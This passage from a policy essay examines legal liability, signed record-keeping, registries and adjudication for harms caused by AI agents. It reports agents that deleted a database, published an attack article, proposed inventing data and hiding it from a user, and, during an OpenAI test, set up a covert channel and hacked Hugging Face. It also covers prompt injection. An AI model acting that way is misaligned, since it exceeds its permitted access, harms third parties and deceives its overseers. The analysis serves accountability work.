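Lawsuits do have an advantage over detailed rules, which can go out of date within months. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that judges have long applied general principles of liability to new situations. He thought state law on negligence and similar wrongs, and the federal ban on unfair business practices, could both apply to AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But Eastland finds few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. If a company's lawyers cannot tell when it would owe damages, the threat of damages can hardly guide its precautions.

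Bessent's argument amounts to a case for stronger liability law, because creators are often not liable for what they build. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change this. Senator Josh Hawley supports a new law, which puts him at odds with much of his party.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan followed with a draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, from 2025, would apply product liability law to AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would create several kinds of legal claim and override state AI regulation, according to the law firm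 Barnes & Thornburg.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product |
| | Deployers | Unauthorised changes or misuse |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | Failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking by an agent they knew, or should have known, was capable of it |
| | Operators | Knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause damage by hacking |
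| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm their agents do, even if they took reasonable care |
| Blackburn's draft | Developers | Negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty |

The details of Hawley and Murphy's tests come from the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would largely solve the problem of proving a developer's intent, because a prosecutor or victim could rely on what the company should have known. Murphy said that executives might go to prison. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an unwanted chair or a disclosed address, and a court might not regard the use of PocketOS's own token as hacking.

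Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would keep small firms out of expensive lawsuits while leaving the victim someone to collect from. But it would also let some deployers avoid paying for their own carelessness, unless the developer could recover its costs from them.

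Trahan's draft goes furthest because it would impose liability regardless of how much care was taken. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares AI developers with people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger. The law already makes such people pay for injuries to their neighbours, even if they took reasonable precautions, because these activities are unusually dangerous. The same rule would cover the $100,000 of damage that the careful deployer's agent did over 10 million actions. A deployer that had to pay for that damage would run the agent only if its work was worth more than the damage.

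The comparison with dynamite fits a model that can break into a bank better than an agent that books flights. Ohm proposed a narrower version that would hold developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. He also suggested letting victims sue both under the hacking law, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

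Strict liability for developers alone could make deployers careless. If Anthropic had to pay in full whenever Claude deleted a database, PocketOS would have less reason to guard its tokens. To counter this, a court could reduce the award when the victim was partly at fault, and let a developer recover from a deployer whose carelessness harmed someone else. Several Republican senators at the hearing worried that regulation would help China overtake the United States. Liability does add to a developer's costs, but somebody already pays for the damage, and under current law it is often the victim.

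Even strict liability may not deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that existing law falls short here but argues that courts and legislators could adapt it. He called for changes to the law again in October in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026). By early December, there were no reports of a vote on Hawley and Murphy's bill or the CLAIM Act.

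### When an agent leaves its assigned task

Justice Washington held that the owners of the privateer *Revenge* could lose no more than their bond and their ship, because the crew had robbed neutral ships instead of taking prizes. A modern deployer could similarly argue that it gave the agent a job and the agent did something else.

There is a fair case for not holding a deployer liable for conduct it had no reason to expect. The deployer cannot guard against such conduct, so making it pay might compensate victims without preventing any harm. The developer may be better able to prevent it. If a model tends to search for passwords when something blocks its way, that tendency probably comes from its training, and every deployer of the model has the same problem. Unlimited liability could also frighten small firms away from useful agents.

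The deployer has the strongest case against liability when a criminal has hijacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. The deployer then resembles a shipowner whose vessel pirates have stolen. But the deployer should have to show that it took reasonable precautions against hijacking, or it would have little reason to take any.

The first argument for full liability is that the deployer chose the agent, decided what it could reach and expected to profit from its work, while the stranger it harmed had no say. Washington's reasons for sparing the owners are also weaker for software. The crew of the *Revenge* kept the silver, and robbing neutrals took time away from the owners' business, but an AI agent keeps nothing for itself. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume while trying to finish the job the company had given it. Courts often hold an employer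 liable for an act it had forbidden if the employee was trying to do the employer's work, and by that test the agent was still doing its assigned job.

It would also be hard to tell where an agent's business ends. Washington could ask whether the captain had examined a ship's papers and sent it to port for judgment. But an agent's instructions come from the deployer, which could define the task narrowly and forbid the agent to harm anyone. Every harmful act would then fall outside the task, and the deployer would never owe more than the cap. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy might not prevent this, because the deployer could make the same argument in terms of foreseeability.

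Making the deployer fully liable to strangers is the better rule when nobody has hijacked the agent. The deployer could try to recover from the developer if the model was at fault. A contract that caps the developer's liability at twelve months' fees would block most of that recovery, so a legislature that adopted full liability would have good reason to restrict such caps.

### Arresting an agent that nobody owns

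A victim also needs someone to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center classify AI systems using categories from medieval English law on animals (described in Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). Under this scheme, New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, is like a pet dog, because it is fairly harmless and has an owner who must answer for it. An AI system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is like a dangerous dog and needs closer regulation.

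AI systems without owners are harder to deal with. People can tolerate the low-risk ones, as they tolerated foxes, but not the dangerous ones, which are like wolves. Such an agent might earn money, write software and create more agents after its makers had lost control of it, and existing law might hold nobody responsible for what it did.

One proposal is to let courts "arrest" such an agent as they arrest a ship. In admiralty law, a claimant can sue the ship itself without finding its owner. The court keeps the ship in port until someone pays the claim or gives security, and can sell it if nobody does. John Munden, the hostage in St Malo, won his ransom money this way.

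A court could arrest an agent by ordering cloud companies to stop running it and ordering banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to freeze its accounts. Anyone who wanted the agent back would have to come forward and answer the claim. If nobody did, the victims could share any money in the accounts.

Arresting an agent would work less well than arresting a ship. Unlike a ship, an agent can have copies running in several countries at once, and any copy the court misses can keep running. A court can also sell a ship to pay the claimants, but an agent's program may be worthless or too dangerous to sell. Arrest would therefore be more useful for stopping further damage than for compensating claimants. Before ordering an arrest, a court would need to know which agent had caused the damage and where it was running.

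## Records an outside judge can trust

A prize court had the ship, its papers and its crew, but a court or arbitrator judging an AI agent has mostly logs, the files that record what the agent did. The company facing the claim usually keeps them. If an entry is missing, the victim may not be able to tell whether the company deleted it or never made it.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for records an outside judge can trust. OpenAI once observed an agent in training draft a summary of its work that proposed inventing missing data and hiding this from the user. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one reason to want better evidence. The paper's system pays a user when signed records prove that an agent broke a rule. It is called insurance but works more like a bond, because the deployer puts up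 its own money.

### Turning a promise into a program

Suppose a deployer promises that its email assistant will send messages only to people on an approved list. The deployer writes this promise as a small program that reads the record of what the assistant did and returns "satisfied" or "violated". The same record always gets the same answer. The deployer also sets a payout, say 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency), and deposits a reserve of 1 ether, enough for ten payouts, in a smart contract.

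The contract stores a fingerprint, or hash, of the promise on a blockchain. The hash is a short code calculated from the promise's file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. The deployer can't add a name to the approved list after a complaint, because the new list would not match the stored hash.

The designers wrote programs for five kinds of rule. The rules can require an agent to get permission before deleting anything, use only certain files or accounts, pay only approved merchants and only up to a cap, send data only to approved recipients, or stop after a set number of actions.

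The payout is a fixed sum for breaking a rule, so nobody has to measure the loss. The system can therefore cover leaked data, which Recourse excludes. If Meta had promised that Muse would not message buyers without the seller's recorded approval, Matt Robb could have claimed the payout when Muse gave away his address. But a fixed sum may be far more or far less than the harm.

### Keeping the records honest

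An agent acts by calling tools, such as one that sends an email or edits a file. Most agent software passes all these calls through one shared point, where the designers' program records the tool, the instruction, the result and any permission the user gave. Installing it once can cover many tools, whereas Recourse needs separate recording and repair code for each.

The records stay on the deployer's computers because they may contain private messages. After each entry, the program calculates a fingerprint of everything recorded so far in that session, signs it and sends it to the user. It also stores a fingerprint on the blockchain, by default every ten new entries or thirty seconds. If the deployer later edits or deletes an entry, the records will no longer match the fingerprints.

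A deployer might also omit an agent's action from the record. To prevent this, the program signs a notice of each tool call beforehand, and the call goes ahead only after the user's software has stored the notice. In 1812 Congress required privateer captains to keep a journal, but nobody ashore had a copy while the ship was at sea.

The user's copy mattered when the designers tested 16 claims on a live blockchain. In two of them, the agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the deployer deleted the entry recording this before any fingerprint reached the blockchain. The user won the claim that included a signed fingerprint and lost the one that didn't. The verifier decided the other 14 claims correctly.

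### From complaint to payment

A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim, normally within thirty days of the end of the session. The user attaches the latest signed fingerprint and posts a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The smart contract sets the payout aside. The deployer then has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, who checks it against the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the agent broke the rule, the user gets the bond back along with the payout; otherwise, the deployer keeps the bond.

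If the deployer sends nothing, or sends a record that doesn't match, the verifier rules against it. Prize courts were similarly hard on merchants who destroyed documents. But a deployer that sends nothing loses only the payout. If the payout is $200, and the record would help the user win $50,000 in a lawsuit, the deployer would rather pay the $200 than send the record. The user would then need a court order to get it.

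The deployer also pays only once per session for each promise broken. If its assistant emails 500 strangers in one session, the deployer pays no more than if it had emailed one, so the payout doesn't deter further violations in that session. The deployer could instead promise a sum for each wrongly sent email, since the record would show how many there were.

A dishonest deployer could also recover its own reserve by posing as a user, making its agent break the rule and collecting the payouts before real users filed claims. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that everyone would see the empty reserve, so the trick would work only once and would ruin the deployer's reputation. Those consequences won't stop a company that plans to disappear. A surety's guarantee would be safer, because the surety would have its own reason to investigate suspicious claims.

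### How many violations the records revealed

The designers tested their rules on three sets of tasks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, for example to make it send money. In τ³-bench, customer service agents for an airline and a shop have to follow a written policy. ClawsBench consists of office work, such as sharing documents. The designers counted a violating run as caught if the rules detected at least one violation in it. They tried the rules first on the records that the software already kept, and then, except in AgentDojo, on more detailed ones:

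| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with better records | False alarms, ordinary records | False alarms, better records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | not retested | 16 of 194 | not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| **All** | **709** | **451 (63.6%)** | **566 (79.8%)** | **20 of 298 (6.7%)** | **22 of 298 (7.4%)** |

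The totals in the last column of catches include AgentDojo's original results. AgentDojo supplied 60 per cent of the violating runs, and its violations were easy to catch because a program can compare a recipient with a list. The designers also knew what the attacks would be, and one of their rules banned messages containing the test's phishing link, a link that a real company would not know in advance.

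The τ³-bench results are a better guide to ordinary business. The rules caught few violations at first because customers gave their consent in conversation, which a simple program can't interpret. The designers then gave the agents a tool that asked customers to approve an exact action and stored the answer as data, and the share of violations caught more than tripled. Most of the violations the rules still missed depended on meaning, such as whether the agent had told the customer something that came from neither the customer nor the agent's tools.

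The ClawsBench figures are much weaker evidence. Three language models voted on which runs broke a rule and flagged only eight. Two people checked a sample of 30 runs and found five violations, only one of which the models had flagged.

Most false alarms also came from information stated in ordinary language. One user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request, but the rule flagged the email because her address wasn't on the approved list. An honest user would not complain about an email he had asked for, but a dishonest one could collect the payout. Even a low rate of such errors could be expensive over millions of actions.

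Better records reduce the payout needed to deter violations. Suppose a deployer gains $2 from each session in which its agent breaks a rule, and only one user in ten notices and files a claim. If the records are good enough to prove 18 per cent of those claims, the deployer pays for 1.8 per cent of violations, so each successful claim must pay about $111 to cancel the gain. If the records can prove 60 per cent, about $33 is enough.

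Keeping the records added little expense or delay. Storing the fingerprints cost less than a cent a session, and recording delayed each tool call by less than a tenth of a second. Filing a claim cost about half a cent in blockchain fees, and the ruling cost about a fifth of a cent. The verifier took about a third of a second to check a record with 10,000 entries. These figures exclude the money held in the reserve and any fee an independent verifier would charge.

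### What the records can't prove

A program can check whether a payment exceeded $100 but not whether an article was unfair. In February 2026 an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting software project. A volunteer rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him, which he called a "hit piece". The records could have proved that the agent published the article, but somebody would still have had to judge whether it was defamatory.

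Records can also be too general to show what an agent did. Many agents can run commands directly on a computer, and a single command can do almost anything. In July an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a mistake in such a command and deleted files from a user's home folder. Even if a rule had required the user to approve the exact command, the record would not have listed the files it was about to delete, and the user might have missed the mistake and approved it. Deployers could give agents a separate tool for deleting files that records each file it deletes, but this would make the agents less flexible.

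Another limit is that fingerprints prove only that nobody has changed an entry since the program signed it, not that the entry is true. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues assume that the deployer installs their program faithfully, and that the agent can't tamper with it or pass work to another agent that keeps no records. A deployer that altered the program could produce a false record with valid fingerprints, just as a merchant could forge a bill of lading and never alter it afterward.

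The best protection is a record kept by someone other than the deployer. A bank knows which payments it received, and an email company knows which messages it delivered. For this reason, Recourse gives the fast route to claims with receipts that an outside provider has signed. If the outside record and the deployer's disagree, the adjudicator at least knows that one of them is wrong.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

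In July 2026, two companies solved a much larger case using records each had kept separately. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents were responsible.

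OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they had set up without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

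Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took login credentials, some private data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

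Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs. It first tried commercial AI models, which refused to analyse the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. It then ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and learned what had happened, but not who was behind the attack.

OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. On 19 July an alert led it to investigate its agents' activity on its systems, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Both investigations also found the same OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account. These matches were strong evidence because neither company could have produced them by altering its own logs.

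OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May a team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test did not have to stop. These warnings could matter a great deal in a negligence case, but Hugging Face could not have found them in its own logs.

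OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI gave them a fuller set after they pointed out gaps in the first. They used AI to analyse much of the material because it was too long to read, and found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated were unreliable in places.

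The investigators had much more access than most victims could hope for, but on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It stands by its conclusions and says that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI cut nothing important to them. It also admits that it negotiated the wording knowing that a bad experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, a concern prize courts didn't have because they didn't depend on invitations from captors.

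Companies' logs may contain other cases that no one has noticed. Fortune (2026) reports that after the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated incidents in which its models had done something similar.

### Who paid for the attack

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and brought in forensic specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against such attacks. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither request and Delangue had not sued, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking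 it*.

The $100 million Hugging Face sought was not an estimate of its losses. Ticong, in *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, advises companies in this position to record staff time and outside expenses from the start, and to record any disruption to their service separately. Without such figures, a court would struggle to award the right sum even if the other company admitted responsibility.

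Verifiable agent insurance would not have paid Hugging Face anything, because only a participant in a session with the agent can file a claim. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about the test, no signed fingerprints and no reserve to claim from. It could have asked a court to order OpenAI to hand over its logs, but only after suing, and for several days it didn't know whom to sue.

### Tracing an agent to a company

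The 1812 Act required a privateer's owners to file their names and a description of the ship before it sailed. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose something similar for AI agents. The person or company responsible for an agent would register it with an independent registry and receive an identifier. A stranger could learn little from the identifier, as with a car's number plate, but the registry could trace it to that person or company if the agent caused harm.

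Shops and banks could decide how much information to ask for. A shop selling a $10 book might ignore the identifier, while a bank might want to know who owned the agent and whether it had permission to move $50,000. The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, including which AI model it used, what it was authorised to do, and by whom.

Agents are harder to register than ships because they can copy themselves or merge with other agents, and some last only milliseconds. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes an imagined household in 2030 whose agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits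 to owning the one that approved the change.

Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two ways of identifying an agent. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible person or company, while "thick" identity separates one agent from another so that the law can penalise the agent itself. Bonds and liability mostly need only thin identity. If one company deployed every copy of an agent, a court can make it pay without knowing which copy acted. Verifiable agent insurance takes this approach by registering a new signing key for every session, so a copied agent's records still lead back to the deployer.

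The same article argues that thin identity will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision, because punishing their owners may not change what the agents do. It proposes a new kind of company, an "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. The company could hold property and be sued. Its agents would need a digital certificate to sign contracts or spend money in its name, and they could pass limited powers to other agents. Agents might then obey the law to protect property they needed for their goals. Nobody yet knows whether agents would respond to fines this way, and an owner can already retrain an agent or switch it off.

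Certificates work best when the other side can insist on seeing one. A bank can refuse a payment from an unidentified agent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, which would have pointed to innocent users. Cloud companies that rent out computers to run agents could help, because they know which customer is paying. Courts would also have to hold owners liable for harm their agents did without a certificate. Otherwise an owner could disown it, much as the owners of the *Revenge* limited their liability for their crew's robberies.

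A registry would also endanger privacy. Someone's agent might book a medical appointment, donate to a political party and look for a divorce lawyer. A registry that linked these actions to a name would be valuable to thieves and governments. People might have to prove more often that they were not agents. Hadfield and colleagues suggest collecting as little data as possible, leaving sensitive details with a neutral third party and releasing them only through a proper legal process.

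A legal process makes sense for a $50,000 theft but would cost more than a $50 loss is worth. For small claims, the registry could forward the complaint to the agent's owner and disclose the owner's name only if the owner failed to reply. The victim could then get paid without learning who the owner was. The verifier in an insurance claim also raises a privacy problem, because it reads the full record of a session, including any private messages. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues mention a possible solution that they have not built, in which the deployer would use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that its agent kept or broke a rule without showing anyone the record.

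## Judging very large numbers of actions

Even when an AI agent's records are complete and accurate, someone has to read them and decide whether the agent did wrong. Prize courts could judge each captured ship individually because there were so few. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American privateers captured at least 1,200 British merchant ships in the War of 1812 and perhaps as many as 2,000, though the true number is unknown. Even 2,000 captures would average only about two a day, spread among courts all along the American coast, and many of those ships never reached port.

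AI agents and features made by Salesforce, a business software company, handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 4 billion for the previous quarter on the same measure. The later figure works out at about 900 tasks a second, so in a little over two seconds Salesforce's software handles as many tasks as there were captures in the whole war.

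Many of these tasks could not hurt anyone. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* says the company counts processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or using a tool as a task. But even if only one task in a hundred changed something in the outside world, agents would still have taken 72 million such actions in three months.

### What a human ruling would cost

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each action, each ruling costs $5. Ruling on all 7.2 billion tasks would cost $36 billion a quarter and take about 1.25 million full-time reviewers. Salesforce's AI agent platform and its data product together bring in about $1 billion a quarter. Ruling on only the 72 million actions would cost $360 million, more than a third of that revenue. Five minutes is also barely enough time to read a short record, and too little to hear both sides.

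A $5 ruling looks more reasonable for expensive actions. It would add at most 2.5 per cent to the average Muse purchase, which is over $200, but spending $5 to judge a calendar entry would make no sense. For most actions, an adjudicator needs a cheaper method, such as using a program to judge every action, judging a random sample, or reviewing only the actions that someone complains about.

### Letting a program judge everything

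Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions and one in a thousand is wrongful. The rule-checking programs tested for verifiable agent insurance caught 63.6 per cent of violating runs and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of the rest. At those rates, a program would flag 636 of the 1,000 wrongful sessions and about 67,000 of the 999,000 lawful ones, so more than 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

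In general, if a fraction r of sessions is wrongful, the program catches a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, the share of its flags that are right is

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The same program can therefore look excellent in a test and do badly in ordinary business. About 70 per cent of the runs in the test contained a violation, so nearly all the flags were right. The table applies the test's rates to other situations:

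| Situation | Wrongful share | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The test itself (1,007 runs) | 70% | 451 | 20 | 96% |
| A million ordinary sessions | 0.1% | 636 | 66,933 | 0.9% |
| The same, with better records | 0.1% | 798 | 73,926 | 1.1% |
| The same, with ordinary records and two unrelated checkers that must agree | 0.1% | 404 | 4,485 | 8% |
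| 1,000 complaints, 300 of them justified | 30% | 191 | 47 | 80% |

If the company automatically paid $200 for each flag, it would pay about $127,000 for wrongful sessions and $13.4 million for lawful ones. For even half the flags to be right, the program could flag no more than about one in 1,570 lawful sessions.

The real rates could be quite different, because many of the test's violations were staged attacks. At the rates from the customer service test alone, the program would correctly flag about 180 of the million sessions and wrongly flag about 19,000, so about 99 per cent of its flags would still be wrong.

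A program like this is more useful for choosing which sessions people should review. Having people review all 67,569 flagged sessions would cost about $338,000, or $531 for each wrongful session found. Reviewing all one million sessions would cost $5 million, or $5,000 for each wrongful session found. Reviewing only the flagged sessions would miss 364 wrongful ones.

Waiting for a complaint helps even more, because sessions that draw complaints are much more likely to be wrongful. If 30 per cent of complaints were justified, four in five of the program's flags on those sessions would be right. The advantage would shrink if dishonest users learned which lawful actions the program tends to flag and complained about those.

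### Checking a random sample

An auditor can also pick actions at random and have people judge them. If a fault affects a fraction q of actions, the chance that a sample of n actions contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions, the auditor must sample about 30,000 actions. At $5 each, that costs $150,000. The required sample is about the same whether the agent has acted a million times or a billion, so the largest companies pay the least per action taken.

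Finding a fault once doesn't show how common it is. A sample of 30,000 actions would contain three examples of the fault on average, but none about 5 per cent of the time and six or more about 8 per cent of the time. To estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent, the auditor would need around 100 examples, which would mean checking a million actions at a cost of $5 million.

Penalties also have to rise as auditors check a smaller share of actions, because the penalty needed to deter a violation is the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If an auditor checks one action in 1,000, deterring a wrongful gain of $2 requires a $2,000 penalty. A sample of 30,000 from Salesforce's 7.2 billion tasks would cover one in 240,000, so the penalty would have to be $480,000, which a court would be very unlikely to impose for a $2 mistake.

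The auditor could instead estimate the total number of wrongful actions. Three in a sample of 30,000, drawn from 30 million, suggest about 3,000 altogether, so a company that gained $2 from each would owe $6,000. This equals a fine of $2,000 for each of the three, but it is easier to defend because it approximates what the company gained. The estimate could still be too high by chance, so a larger sample would be fairer when a lot of money is at stake.

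None of this compensates victims outside the sample unless someone looks for them. Copies of an agent share faults, so once an auditor has found one example, the company can search its records for the same pattern and repay everyone affected.

Sampling is a poor defence against rare disasters. Checking one agent in 1,000 would have had only an even chance of including any of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the damage might have been done before the check. Auditors should therefore check dangerous actions more often, perhaps reviewing every transfer above $10,000 but only one small purchase in 1,000.

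The auditor must also draw the sample, and only after the deployer has stored fingerprints of its records. A company that knew which actions the auditor would check could tidy up those and neglect the rest.

### Waiting for complaints

Complaints point to actions that upset somebody, and the person complaining often brings evidence. Matt Robb could show the messages in which Muse gave away his address. But someone whose agent paid $2 too much for a hotel room may never know. Even if he finds out, he will sensibly let it go if complaining takes a quarter of an hour that he values at $5. A company can take a lot of money in such small amounts without receiving many complaints.

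YouTube has run a system of this kind since 2007. Its Content ID software compares every uploaded video with recordings supplied by copyright owners. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks it, or redirects its advertising revenue to the owner, depending on which the owner has chosen. Owners choose the revenue more than 90 per cent of the time. The software thus transfers uploaders' earnings to copyright owners without a ruling, and it is up to the uploader to object.

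TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* follows that year's claims through the system:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Automated system's claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Claims still contested after YouTube's own process | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | Fewer than 107 |

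The low rate of disputes may not mean that nearly all the claims were right. In a small test reported in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) uploaded 790 private videos of old classical music, using recordings that nobody should claim under YouTube's own rules. Content ID produced claims on 359 of them, or 45 per cent. It also missed 45 per cent of 4,000 recordings that were under copyright.

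The software named the right composition in 93 per cent of the claims on the classical videos, but it matched the wrong recording in every case. For example, it might match a 1960s performance of a Bach suite to one from 2010. Copyright owners supply the information about who owns what, and YouTube doesn't ask them when a copyright expires. A checker for AI agents could go wrong in the same way if it correctly established that an agent moved a file, then relied on the deployer's word that the agent had the right to move it. Prize courts spent most of their effort on ownership for the same reason.

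The 45 per cent figure comes from classical music, where many performers record the same pieces and their recordings are easy to confuse, so it doesn't show the error rate for all claims, which nobody knows. Uploaders defeated 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 per cent of the total, but some uploaders gave up on good cases. The digital rights group EFF argues that creators are afraid to dispute a claim in case they lose their channel. If an uploader persists and the owner files a successful removal request, YouTube takes down the video and records a strike against the channel.

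People also object more when they have more to lose. Uploaders appealed 9.9 per cent of removals that copyright owners requested through an ordinary web form, about twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. Losing a video is worse than losing some advertising money, but the web form also attracts more false claims, which may explain part of the difference. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13 per cent of manual Content ID claims and 0.54 per cent of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may handle the more doubtful cases, so the gap doesn't prove that the software is more accurate.

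Most uploaders who won did so because the copyright owner dropped the claim or failed to answer within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study of 29 disputes in which the owner approved eight and let 21 expire. An owner that makes millions of claims has little reason to defend each one and faces no penalty when it loses, whereas a privateer who seized ships this carelessly would have owed damages.

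### European rulings that platforms can ignore

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge social media companies' decisions, such as removing a post, suspending an account or leaving up something a user has reported. Most challenges go to the company first. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested about 165 million decisions this way in two years, and that companies reversed around 30 per cent of them. This reversal rate shows that companies make many mistakes the first time, at least among the decisions that users contest.

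Users can then go to an outside dispute body, usually for free. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and could consider about half of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It decided about 10,300 cases, taking 65 days on average. It saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of the decided cases, and it disagreed with the company in 59 per cent of those 2,907.

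In the other 7,378 cases, the company did not send the content, so the user won by default. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. More than 5,000 people brought suitable complaints about suspensions, but Appeals Centre Europe could examine the evidence in fewer than 150 of these cases. Some companies said they couldn't find the content. Users with suspended accounts were therefore the least likely to get a ruling based on the evidence, even though they had the most to lose.

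A default ruling in Europe also has much less effect than one on YouTube. YouTube holds a disputed video's advertising revenue and pays it to the uploader if the copyright owner doesn't reply. European dispute bodies hold nothing, and companies don't have to follow their rulings. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found that content was eventually handled as it recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 per cent at Meta. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights. Ruling against a silent company only works if the adjudicator controls something the company wants, such as the ship in a prize court or, for AI agents, perhaps a bond.

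### Group claims and bounties

An organisation can bring complaints that no individual would find worthwhile. If an agent wrongly takes $2 from each of 50,000 people, none of them will hire a lawyer, but a consumer group or law firm might well pursue the $100,000 for a share of it. The deployer's records would identify the people affected. American companies often ban group lawsuits in their customer contracts, but a stranger harmed by an agent has not agreed to such a ban.

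Experienced complainants also choose their cases well. Three organisations that monitor online hatred and similar problems brought more than 1,000 disputes to Appeals Centre Europe about posts that companies had left up. They won 68 per cent of the disputes it reviewed, according to *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* by Hughes (2026), the centre's chief executive. The Spanish and Portuguese consuls who sued over captured ships also had the advantage of bringing case after case. But the organisations had no way to enforce the decisions in their favour, and most of the posts stayed online.

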